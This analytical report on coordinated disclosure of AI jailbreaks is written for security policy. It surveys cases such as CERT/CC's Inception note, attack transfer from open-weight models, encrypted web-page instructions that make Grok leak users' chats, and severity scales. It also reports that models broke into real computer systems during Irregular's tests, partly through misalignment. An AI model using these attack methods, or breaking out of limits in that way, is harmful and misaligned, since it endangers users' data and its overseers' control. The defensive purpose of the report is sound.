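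Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, warned in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that closed models may have similar weaknesses. But closed developers don't release their models' parameters, so outsiders have fewer ways to exploit any weaknesses.

These results make it less useful to keep jailbreaks for open-weight models secret, because someone who can tamper with the model doesn't need a jailbreak. Secrecy still helps against people who lack the skill or computing power to tamper with a large model, and against those who use it through a hosting company, since they could use a jailbreak just by pasting in some text.

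A new version may not stop old jailbreaks. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, refused every harmful request they asked directly. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked unchanged on all the requests, and the test took about 15 minutes of effort. They used DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a classifier just as a closed developer can, but it had not blocked this public jailbreak.

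### What early notice can still achieve

FAR.AI's policy is to report patchable flaws to the developer, and to tell the wider community about flaws that are unpatched or can't be patched. This is sensible if secrecy would only hide the danger from people who could prepare for it. But a developer that can't recall its model may still be able to make good use of a few weeks' warning.

The warning is most valuable before the model comes out, when the developer can still delay the release, add the attack to its tests and retrain the model if necessary. The developer can also find out what an attacker would gain from the model without its safeguards. OpenAI did this in 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3,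 a closed OpenAI model. Another jailbreak matters much less if the model passes such a test. If the model fails, the developer has a strong reason not to publish the parameters, whether or not it can fix the jailbreak.

After an open model is released, early notice of a flaw can improve the next version. It doesn't fix the copies already in use, but those become less attractive to attackers as more capable models appear. Early notice would help most with an attack that hijacks AI agents, because the companies running the agents want to upgrade. For a jailbreak that gives access to dangerous knowledge, the main benefit is keeping the same weakness out of the next, more capable model.

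The developer can also publish a filter or classifier for others to run alongside the model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) investigates using a small model to screen prompts before the main model receives them. Jailbreaks for large models often work on small ones too, so an unsafe answer from the small model could be a warning. A company that uses the model to read customers' email has good reason to install such a filter, but a home user who wants harmful answers will leave it out.

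Finally, the developer can warn the companies that host its model, so they have a filter running by the publication date. Hosts serve many people who could not run a large model themselves. But each host told could also leak the secret, so it may be best to tell them only once there is a filter to install.

### Practising where nobody can see

An open-weight model can also help someone attack closed ones. In 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues used a program to find strings of text that made small open-weight models answer harmful requests. Some of the same strings worked on closed commercial models, as they reported in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

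Strings of this kind now work much less well on the better-defended closed models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used an improved search on a small open-weight model to find a string that succeeded 82% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings meant to hijack AI agents. Those built on a small Qwen model succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time on most of the other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and up to 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

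Other techniques transfer better. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) introduces a method that worked 47% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 19% on GPT-5, where the earlier methods in the comparison all failed. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 attacks that had worked on OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model and replayed them unchanged on closed models. The attacks succeeded much more often against models from OpenAI and Google than against two Claude models, where the average success rate was at most 16%.

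Images may be a bigger problem. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that attacks using images altered with the help of other models succeeded 69% and 77% of the time on two Claude versions. These attacks make a model misread a picture and don't get it to reveal dangerous knowledge, but they could still mislead an agent that acts on what it sees.

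A large public competition suggests that attacks transfer more easily from strong models to weak ones than the other way round. Participants tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), the 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that broke a large open-weight Qwen model never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. An embargo is therefore most useful for an attack developed against one of the best-defended models, since such an attack probably threatens nearly every other developer too.

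An attacker who prepares many attacks may succeed even if each one has only a 1% chance of working. If 100 attacks on a closed model each had an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be about 63%. The actual chance is probably lower because similar attacks tend to fail together. The attacker also has to try them on the closed model, which gives its developer an opportunity to notice.

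Most of the preparation would still happen out of sight, because the attacker can run an automatic search for days on a private copy of an open-weight model and keep only the best results. The attacker can also use open-weight models to write attacks and judge the answers. Timm and colleagues similarly had a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro draft most of the harmful requests for their own tests and asked other open-weight models to rate them, because closed models often refused.

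During an embargo, someone who has heard a rumour about the attack could develop a working version on a private copy of an open model before any closed developer saw a suspicious request. The closed developers' repairs would not interrupt this work, because the private copy would remain vulnerable.

Releasing a repaired open-weight model early could make the jailbreak easier to find. Anyone could give the same prompts to the old and new versions and look for requests that only the new one refuses. They could also compare the parameters of both versions to study what the extra training changed. Open-weight developers should therefore hold back a repaired version until the publication date, unless attackers are already using the jailbreak.

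## What happened when AI attacks were reported to several developers

On 25 April 2025, CERT/CC published note VU#667211 about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. It had told most of the companies seven weeks earlier, as it would for a software flaw. This is the clearest case of how AI developers respond when a coordinator gives several of them the same confidential report and a publication date.

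### Two jailbreaks, eight services

David Kuszmar reported the first jailbreak, called Inception, which places one fictional scenario inside another until the model stops applying its rules. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which begins by asking the model how it should not answer. Inception worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI, according to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Almost the same wording worked on every affected system, so CERT/CC concluded that many popular AI systems shared a weakness.

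The note records when CERT/CC told each developer:

| Developer | Told | Notice | Status in CERT/CC's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI | 6 March 2025 | 50 days | Unknown, no statement |
| DeepSeek | 6 March 2025 | 50 days | "Not affected" by Inception, unknown for the second jailbreak |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 days | Unknown, no statement |
| X (for Grok) | 8 April 2025 | 17 days | Unknown, no statement |

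CERT/CC's usual 45 days from 6 March would have ended on 20 April, so the first five developers had slightly longer than the default. X had about a third as long as they did, which is enough time to add a filter or a crude safety classifier, but probably not to build a precise one. CERT/CC does not explain why it notified Meta and X later. It may have added them as the case grew, as it often does with software vendors.

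Microsoft has no entry, although the note lists Copilot as affected by both jailbreaks. Copilot relied heavily on OpenAI's models, so CERT/CC may have expected a fix by OpenAI to cover it. But Microsoft runs its own safeguards around those models and would have needed to check them. Someone may have told Microsoft informally, but the note has no record of it.

At least five of the seven developers that CERT/CC notified had also released open-weight models: DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and the developer of Grok. They could change their own online services, but the note has no advice for companies that host those models or for people who run downloaded copies. It also does not say whether the jailbreaks worked on the open-weight models.

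### One public reply

DeepSeek was the only developer whose statement CERT/CC published. It replied on 27 March, three weeks after CERT/CC told it about the jailbreaks. The example it received apparently showed the model revealing its internal parameters and its system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives a model. DeepSeek said nothing had leaked because the model had made these up. It called the attack a traditional jailbreak "rather than an architectural-level vulnerability" and promised to keep improving the model's safeguards.

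DeepSeek had a reasonable point about the leak, since models often invent such details. But it did not deny that the attack got past its safeguards. It marked itself "not affected" by Inception while describing the attack as a jailbreak, and CERT/CC listed its service as affected anyway. The two seem to have disagreed more about what "affected" means than about what the model did. A software vendor can settle that question by checking whether its product contains the faulty code, but an AI developer first has to decide whether a successful jailbreak counts as a flaw.

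The note also says that various affected vendors provided statements and altered their services to stop the jailbreak. It doesn't name them, and the only statement it lists is DeepSeek's, which mentions no specific change. Some developers may have answered in private, but customers could not tell from the note which services were safe.

A developer listed as "unknown" may still have acted on the report. Kuszmar had earlier reported a different jailbreak that affected ChatGPT, and CERT/CC told OpenAI about it on 16 December 2024. CERT/CC updated OpenAI's entry 45 days later, on 30 January 2025, which suggests that CERT/CC published the notice on its default schedule. That entry also lists OpenAI's status as "unknown", but the same notice says OpenAI had mitigated the weakness and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson thanking the finder.

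OpenAI commented publicly when the notice was about its product alone, but not when it was one of seven developers in a shared case. A company may feel less pressure to explain itself when its rivals have the same problem. Two cases aren't enough to establish that, and OpenAI may have had less to say about the second report.

CERT/CC judged the two shared jailbreaks to be low in severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because they affected so many services. CERT/CC's data record for the note has no severity score, and no CVE number to link a developer's later announcement of a fix to the original report.

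The jailbreaks seem to have stayed secret until 25 April, when CERT/CC says they became public. But the secrecy probably protected few people, because attackers who had never heard of Inception had plenty of other methods. A few days later, The Hacker News reported that researchers had described three other attacks on leading AI systems in recent months. One disguised instructions as a configuration file, and another inserted a false reply into the conversation's history. Futurism also described a technique that got past the safeguards of all the major models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Copilot and Claude 3.7.

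### Whether the repairs lasted

CERT/CC last revised the note on 29 April 2025, four days after publishing it, whereas it kept revising its Log4Shell notice for more than two years. Nobody has maintained a similar public record of which models are still vulnerable to Inception, so later evidence comes mostly from one of the finders.

Kuszmar gave a longer account in *IEEE Spectrum* in July 2026. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, summarises the findings. Working with people from CERT/CC's parent institute, Kuszmar had identified seven jailbreaks that got large language models to produce dangerous material, including instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium. Two of the seven worked on Claude. Kuszmar reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved".

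A few days before Anthropic's IPO, the finder tried Inception on Claude again and says the same prompts still worked. According to the report, published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic did not answer the finder's messages about this. It does not appear to have replied publicly either.

This is one person's account, reported second-hand, and it doesn't show how useful Claude's answers were. If it is accurate, the failure was more basic than missing a new variation of the attack, because even a simple filter would have caught the original prompts. Anthropic might have decided the answers were too harmless to block, but then "resolved" was a misleading label.

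A fix can also be lost when a developer replaces the model. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, tested its catalogue on three Claude models. It found 130 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.7 and 91 that worked on the next version, Opus 4.8. Only 11 worked on Fable 5, but Anthropic withdrew that model before the testing was finished. Newer versions stopped many old jailbreaks, but many others survived at least one upgrade. A developer that marks a jailbreak as resolved should retest it on every new model, and a coordinator could ask for the results.

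Developers sometimes dispute that a jailbreak worked. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a claimed jailbreak by reviewing recent use of its models. It told SecurityWeek that it had found no evidence of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Such a review may miss misuse that the developer's staff and classifiers don't recognise, and outsiders cannot repeat it because they don't have the conversations.

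In July 2026, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a technique that worked on all the leading models, and withheld it. Withholding a technique keeps it from attackers, but if the finder also withholds it from developers, they don't know what to fix. A coordinator could help by privately confirming that the jailbreak works and telling the public only which developers need to act.

### Reports from 2023 and 2024

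The first widely noticed attack on several developers' models came in July 2023, when Zou, Wang and colleagues published automatically generated strings of text. A search adjusted each string to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier, 2023) gives success rates of 66% on Google's PaLM-2, 53.6% on OpenAI's GPT-4 and 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude 2.

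Marking all three developers simply as "affected" would have hidden this difference. But Anthropic was also vulnerable, because an attacker who could try 50 different strings might expect about one success.

Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* presented the result as a weakness in language models generally, and a Google spokesperson likewise told SC Media that it was "an issue across LLMs". The spokesperson said Google had built safeguards into its chatbot Bard, including some like those suggested in the research, and would keep improving them. That is a sensible response to a problem with no complete fix, but it gives a coordinator no date by which Google would be ready.

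Jailbreaks found on small open-weight models still transferred to leading systems three years later, according to a guest on CyberScoop's podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*.

*Day 9｜Jailbreak* (chichi0513, 2026), a Taiwanese blog post about AI security, describes two attacks that Microsoft found and made public in 2024. Crescendo, published in April, starts with harmless questions and uses the model's own answers to lead it gradually towards forbidden ones, usually in fewer than ten exchanges. Skeleton Key, published in June, gets a model to add a warning to a dangerous answer instead of refusing. Both worked to some degree on versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, and Skeleton Key also worked on Mistral's models.

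Microsoft strengthened its own AI products against Crescendo. Those changes helped its customers, but not people who had downloaded Llama, one of the open-weight models it tested. Microsoft also sells AI products that compete with some of those it tested. A finder in that position can start fixing its own products the day it discovers an attack, while its rivals have to wait until it tells them. It could use an outside coordinator to show that it had given everyone a fair amount of time.

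### An attack that steals users' data

In 2026, Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, found that an attacker could hide encrypted instructions in a web page. If a user asked Grok to summarise the page, it could decrypt and follow the instructions, and send the user's chats or other private information to the attacker. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Utevsky's method also got past safety rules in Gemini.

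Both services seem to check for danger too early. According to SC Media, safeguards usually scan the text as it arrives, when the instructions still look meaningless. Townsend (2026), in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, explains that the instructions become readable only later, inside an environment the service trusts. Each developer therefore has to add a check after decryption or limit what its model can send out.

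Grok's developer learned of the flaw in June, but Grok was still leaking data when SC Media published its report on 20 August, 51 to 80 days later. Even 51 days was three times as long as X had received in the 2025 case, so lack of time does not look like the main problem.

Publishing at that point was defensible, although it revealed to attackers a method that still worked. While the flaw was secret, users had no way of knowing that they could protect themselves by not giving Grok unfamiliar pages to read. Grok's users also did not depend on Google's repair, so there was little reason to make either company wait for the other.

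Earlier the same week, someone had demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which a hidden input made the assistant reveal a password. Different people can find related weaknesses in rival products at about the same time, and each may report only the one they tested. A coordinator who received all the reports could ask every company with a similar assistant to check its own.

### Four announcements about one faulty test

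The clearest example of developers failing to coordinate publication involves an incident during testing rather than an attack. In May 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems while the testing company Irregular was measuring their hacking abilities. Irregular told the developers in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026).

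OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the test systems had a live connection to the internet. The models behaved this way without a jailbreak. CyberScoop notes that the escapes from test environments that summer happened during evaluations of hacking ability, with the safeguards switched off.

The four developers made their announcements separately:

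- International Business Times' *An OpenAI Model Recently Breached Its Testing Environment, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure on 31 July, and treated it as a second case that resembled OpenAI's.
- In August, the technology site The Next Web reported that one testing company was behind the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.
- Google came last. It confirmed in a Bloomberg story of 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

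Irregular then confirmed that all four developers had disclosed the same issue. Constantin argues that four developers independently losing control of their models would suggest that the models had become dangerously capable, whereas one faulty test environment points to poor management of a supplier. For about seven weeks, the public had reason to believe the first explanation.

Anthropic said that misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, was also partly responsible. Kobie (2026) reports in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that the company adjusted its training as well as its security before it resumed testing. Anthropic's explanation deserves some weight because the company had little to gain from it and could have blamed Irregular alone. The developers had one shared fault to correct, but some may also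 have had faults of their own.

Secrecy was less useful here than it is with a jailbreak, because attackers could not have used an announcement to repeat the incident once Irregular had disconnected its test systems from the internet. The owners of the affected systems needed to know immediately, and other testing companies could have used the warning to check their own connections. A joint announcement would also have made the common cause obvious from the start.

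The seven-week spread shows that telling four developers about the same problem at roughly the same time was not enough to produce one shared account. Someone had to propose a date and draft the announcement, and Irregular was an awkward candidate because its own test was at fault. The spread does not show that the developers would break an embargo, because none of them had a rival's unfinished fix to protect.

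iGuRu.gr reports that Inception's finder connected Anthropic's silence about the jailbreak with Claude agents entering outside systems. Irregular's tests don't support that connection, since they did not involve getting past the model's refusals.

### How much these cases can show

The four cases from December 2024 onwards in which someone is known to have told a developer before publication differ in almost every respect:

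| Case | Who learned before the public | Time before publication | Open-weight developers included | What happened to the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT jailbreak, 2024–25 | OpenAI | Apparently 45 days | No | OpenAI mitigated it |
| Inception and the second jailbreak, 2025 | Seven developers | 17 to 50 days | At least five of the seven | CERT/CC says some services changed; the finder says Inception still works on Claude |
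| Encrypted instructions, 2026 | Grok's developer | 51 to 80 days | Grok's developer | Grok was still leaking data at publication |
| Irregular's faulty test, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google | From days to about seven weeks | Not relevant to the fault | Anthropic changed its security and training |

Only the second case was an attempt to coordinate disclosure of an attack across many AI developers. It shows that a coordinator can contact most of the leading developers, including a Chinese one, and publish close to its usual deadline without an obvious leak. The main purpose of an embargo is to give developers time to repair their models before publication, and the case doesn't show that they did so.

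The lack of a leak is also weak evidence that a larger group could keep such a secret. The seven developers held it for a combined 305 days. At the rather pessimistic leak rate used earlier, one leak per recipient every 2,000 days, a secret shared this way would survive about 86% of the time if nobody rediscovered it. At the same rate, 40 developers with 50 days' notice each would keep it only 37% of the time.

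These cases are also unrepresentative because of how they became public. Finders have more reason to write about a developer they are unhappy with, and journalists have more reason to report a flaw that still works. A jailbreak that a developer quietly repairs may never become public. 0DIN's catalogue, which contained 130 jailbreaks that worked on one Claude model, gives an idea of how much remains out of view. The public cases may therefore make developers look slower than they usually are. But they would also leave out any embargo that failed because criminals found the attack and kept quiet.

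The age of these cases is another problem. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said in the December 2025 talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Testers still broke every leading system, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In early 2025, keeping one jailbreak secret achieved little because another was easy to find. If finding a jailbreak takes skilled people many hours, secrecy can delay attackers for longer, at least those who can't get the same help from a model that is easier to break.

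None of these cases involved an attack so dangerous that nearly every capable model needed protection before the public heard about it. CERT/CC rated its two jailbreaks low in severity, Grok's users needed a fix only from Grok's developer, and Irregular's problem was an accident.

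## Channels and severity scales that AI developers share

On 28 March 2025, halfway through CERT/CC's embargo on Inception, some of the developers it had contacted announced their own private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. The Forum has not said whether its members used the channel for Inception. Since then, researchers have built a tool for reporting one flaw to many developers, and Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks.

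### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Every member signed the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

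- flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks and tampered training data
- threats, such as people trying to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop weapons

The agreement is meant for risks to national security and public safety, especially chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It easily covers a jailbreak that gives access to dangerous knowledge, but may not cover an attack that makes an assistant leak one user's mail.

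Sharing is voluntary, and the published terms set no deadline for repairs and no date for publication. The agreement gives members a standing channel through which they could arrange an embargo. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic published. That comes close to coordinated disclosure, although the Forum did not say how much notice the researchers got.

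The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this helped them make their models safer. It does not give the number of jailbreaks, an example of a repair or the time repairs took. In May the Forum again reported "concrete" improvements without describing any.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether members share every serious jailbreak or only a few old ones. The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but a yearly total of jailbreaks shared would not help an attacker.

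### Developers outside the Forum

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is the most important closed-model developer outside the Forum. Open-weight developers outside it include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver among the companies that have published policies for managing severe AI risks, so these four are natural candidates to join.

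The Inception jailbreak worked on eight services. Five belong to Forum members, but the Forum would miss the other three, which are DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral AI. If the jailbreak had given access to dangerous knowledge, an attacker could have used any of those three.

Membership does not guarantee strong safeguards either. Google is a member, and its Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

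In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI developers. In May it was still working on this and named no partners.

### What rivals are reluctant to share

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, for example on prices. Warning a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to violate it. It would be riskier for the largest developers to agree to hold back their products until all of them had a fix, and it might also be riskier for them to shut out a smaller competitor. An embargo organiser should therefore ask developers to keep the attack secret until a certain date, and let each one decide when to release its own products and fixes.

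The Forum says its legal arrangements ensure antitrust compliance and protect intellectual property. It also requires members to use the information only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards, testing their own models or preparing for incidents. A member could train its classifier on a jailbreak that a rival had shared, but could not use the jailbreak to win the rival's customers.

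Trade secrets hinder sharing repairs more than sharing attacks. A developer can describe a jailbreak without revealing much about its own model. Explaining how its new classifier catches the jailbreak may give away years of work, though developers without a suitable classifier need that explanation most.

Some members also accuse rivals of distillation, which means copying a model by training on its answers. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of this. A large set of prompts with a model's full answers could help a rival repair its own safeguards, but could also help it copy the model. The agreement covers information about people who manipulate or misuse models, so a company accused of copying might be invited to a channel where members were discussing the alleged copying.

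A neutral coordinator can get around some of this distrust. In 2025 CERT/CC told DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic about the Inception attack on the same day, and none of them had to send anything to a competitor. A report can also describe an attack without including the answers it produced.

The Forum also worries that developers will share less if taking part exposes them to regulatory reporting duties. It published that warning a month before one member's report led to the withdrawal of another member's model, Fable 5.

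### One report for many developers

Finders outside the member companies cannot use the Forum's channel, so they have to approach each developer separately. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had formal routes for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, both companies require finders to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Neither agreement clearly allows a finder to warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

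Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. A complete fix does, but Anthropic's three-week repair in June 2026 shows that a developer can do something useful much sooner. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed evidence of a universal jailbreak to the address that Grok's developer gives for such reports, and received only an automatic reply.

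Anthropic's newer programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much better suited to an embargo. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and finders may report it to other affected developers.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, coordinators and incident databases. Three accept anonymous reports, eight coordinate with other organisations and nine allow public disclosure. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Only the CERT/CC and Google forms include a question about whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, although a coordinator has to know this before proposing an embargo.

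The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and CERT/CC. None of the developers was Chinese. The result was FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one report into many:

1. The finder answers three yes-or-no questions, about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last one leads to guidance on contacting the right authorities, because even sending the evidence may be illegal.
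2. The tool asks further questions that depend on those answers. The form can run to 30 fields, but only six are compulsory.
3. The finder names the affected models, and the tool suggests developers, coordinators and databases that should know.
4. The finder chooses among them, and the tool sends each one the same report in a format that its computers can process. By default the tool keeps no copy. The finder can also download the report and send it privately.

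FLARE-AI has a public demo, and several organisations have promised to connect their systems to it. Security researchers used early versions to write up real flaws they had found. But Longpre and colleagues leave the tool's effect on reporting to future research and don't say how many reports have been sent through it. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as an early-stage project that depends on developers choosing to engage.

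The tool saves a finder from filling in a dozen forms, but it does not run an embargo. It suggests developers based on the models the finder names, so someone still has to test the attack on other models. It also sends the details before anyone has agreed to keep them secret, and the suggested recipients can include incident databases. For a dangerous jailbreak, a finder would do better to send the report only to CERT/CC at first. CERT/CC could then open a case in VINCE and settle the terms before telling the developers how the attack works.

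### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Once several developers have a report, they need to agree how serious it is. In July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of the scale it is developing with other companies, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
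| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | Success across many of them |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and prompting skill an attack takes | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get the technique | The technique is public, or nearly as easy to find |

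The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. The developer can raise the calculated level but not lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak uncovered a previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if a fix would take a long time.

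Anthropic, for example, rates a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and rates getting the model to produce a database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

Suppose a jailbreak had let a model find the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021, and no other tool could find it. The capability gain would have been large. The same jailbreak would provide no capability gain today, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because attackers can now find the flaw with any scanner.

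In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. The Forum's proposal may have a better chance than Anthropic's draft of becoming a common standard, because the Forum's members include OpenAI, which was not in the initial group working on that draft.

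### Using the score to decide on an embargo

It would be convenient to have a rule that any jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above gets an embargo. Discoverability makes such a rule unreliable. A technique that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder is keeping secret, scores 0 on that axis. If it leaks, it gets the full score. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4 and two jailbreaks score as follows:

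| Jailbreak | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponisation | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful and secret | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate and public | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The totals are equal, but only the first jailbreak could be embargoed, because the second is no longer secret. Anthropic is measuring danger, and a public jailbreak is more dangerous than the same one kept secret. An embargo organiser should instead judge the harm by the first three axes and use discoverability separately, to test whether secrecy can still work.

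Raising a jailbreak's severity level when no fix is near causes a similar problem, because the lack of a fix makes the jailbreak more serious but also weakens the case for delaying disclosure.

The scale also has no axis for the number of developers affected. Breadth counts targets and kinds of attack, so a jailbreak that works on one company's model can score as high as one that works on twenty. CERT/CC, by contrast, thought its two jailbreaks from 2025 were riskier because they affected so many services.

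Scoring by capability gain can make a widely shared jailbreak look harmless. If a jailbreak works on ten equally capable models, each developer could argue that its own model adds nothing because an attacker could get the same help from the other nine, and all ten could record a score of zero. A coordinator could prevent this by scoring the jailbreak once for everyone, against the tools attackers would have if all ten models were protected. The score should still be low if another equally capable model gives the same help without a jailbreak, because an embargo would protect very little.

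Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, so it can't rate a jailbreak that helps someone make a biological weapon. It also works poorly for hijacked AI agents, because the attacker may gain access to someone's files without gaining any hacking skill. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on a model that controls a company's systems than on a customer service chatbot. Its author favours developing the scale alongside AIVSS, a rating system for AI flaws that starts with the risks of agents. This would fill a real gap, although the author helped to found AIVSS and so is not neutral.

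Experience with software also suggests caution about relying on a single severity score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and US government agencies used to set repair deadlines by its scores. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA replaced those rules with a decision procedure because a severity score alone leaves out facts such as whether attackers are using the flaw. Embargo decisions also need to consider such facts separately from severity.

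Letting developers do the scoring is another difficulty, because a developer has a reason to rate jailbreaks of its own model as minor. A rule against lowering the total does not help if the individual scores are too low. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want finders to be able to appeal to an independent expert. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, proposed that the US government collect reports of jailbreaks and assess their severity. That would remove the developers' conflict of interest, but developers may be slow to send reports after what happened to Fable 5.

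### An evaluator that sorts flaws instead of scoring them

Transluce, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, decides whom to warn without using a score. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) divides flaws into two groups. One group, "security vulnerabilities", covers reproducible flaws that most people agree are undesirable, that could soon help malicious people do real harm, and that have a feasible technical fix. Transluce generally tells the developer about these flaws first and publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer by agreement if the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the flaw.

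Most of what Transluce finds falls into the other group, "behavioural flaws", such as a model flattering its users, deceiving them or handling mental health badly. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice, considering whether a fix is likely in the time available and whether secrecy would make the public safer. Someone choosing a chatbot benefits from knowing that it gives bad advice to people in distress, and an attacker gains little from knowing it.

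Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks and the most severe hacking and biology cases as security vulnerabilities, but its definition also requires a specific fix, which many of them lack. Having no fix is a reason for a higher rating on Anthropic's scale, but under Transluce's definition it could mean that the developer gets no advance notice. Transluce's approach makes more sense for an embargo, provided that a partial defence such as a classifier counts as a fix. If nothing can be done, Transluce can still withhold the dangerous details, which it says it may need to do for open-weight models.

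When an attack might transfer, Transluce may also tell other developers and the companies that host the affected models. This provision is useful, though optional, and the CJS scale has no equivalent. Transluce may also give no notice to a developer that retaliates against researchers or that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy protecting them from legal action. This could encourage developers to adopt better policies. But if a jailbreak gives access to dangerous knowledge, leaving out a capable developer would be unsafe, however badly it had behaved.

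Any confidentiality agreements Transluce has signed also override its policy. An evaluator with early access to one developer's model may therefore be the first to find a jailbreak that works on every developer's models, but have no right to warn the others.

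## Embargo designs for dozens of AI developers

Suppose a finder brings a coordinator a jailbreak that works on models from 40 developers. The coordinator could handle it in five ways:

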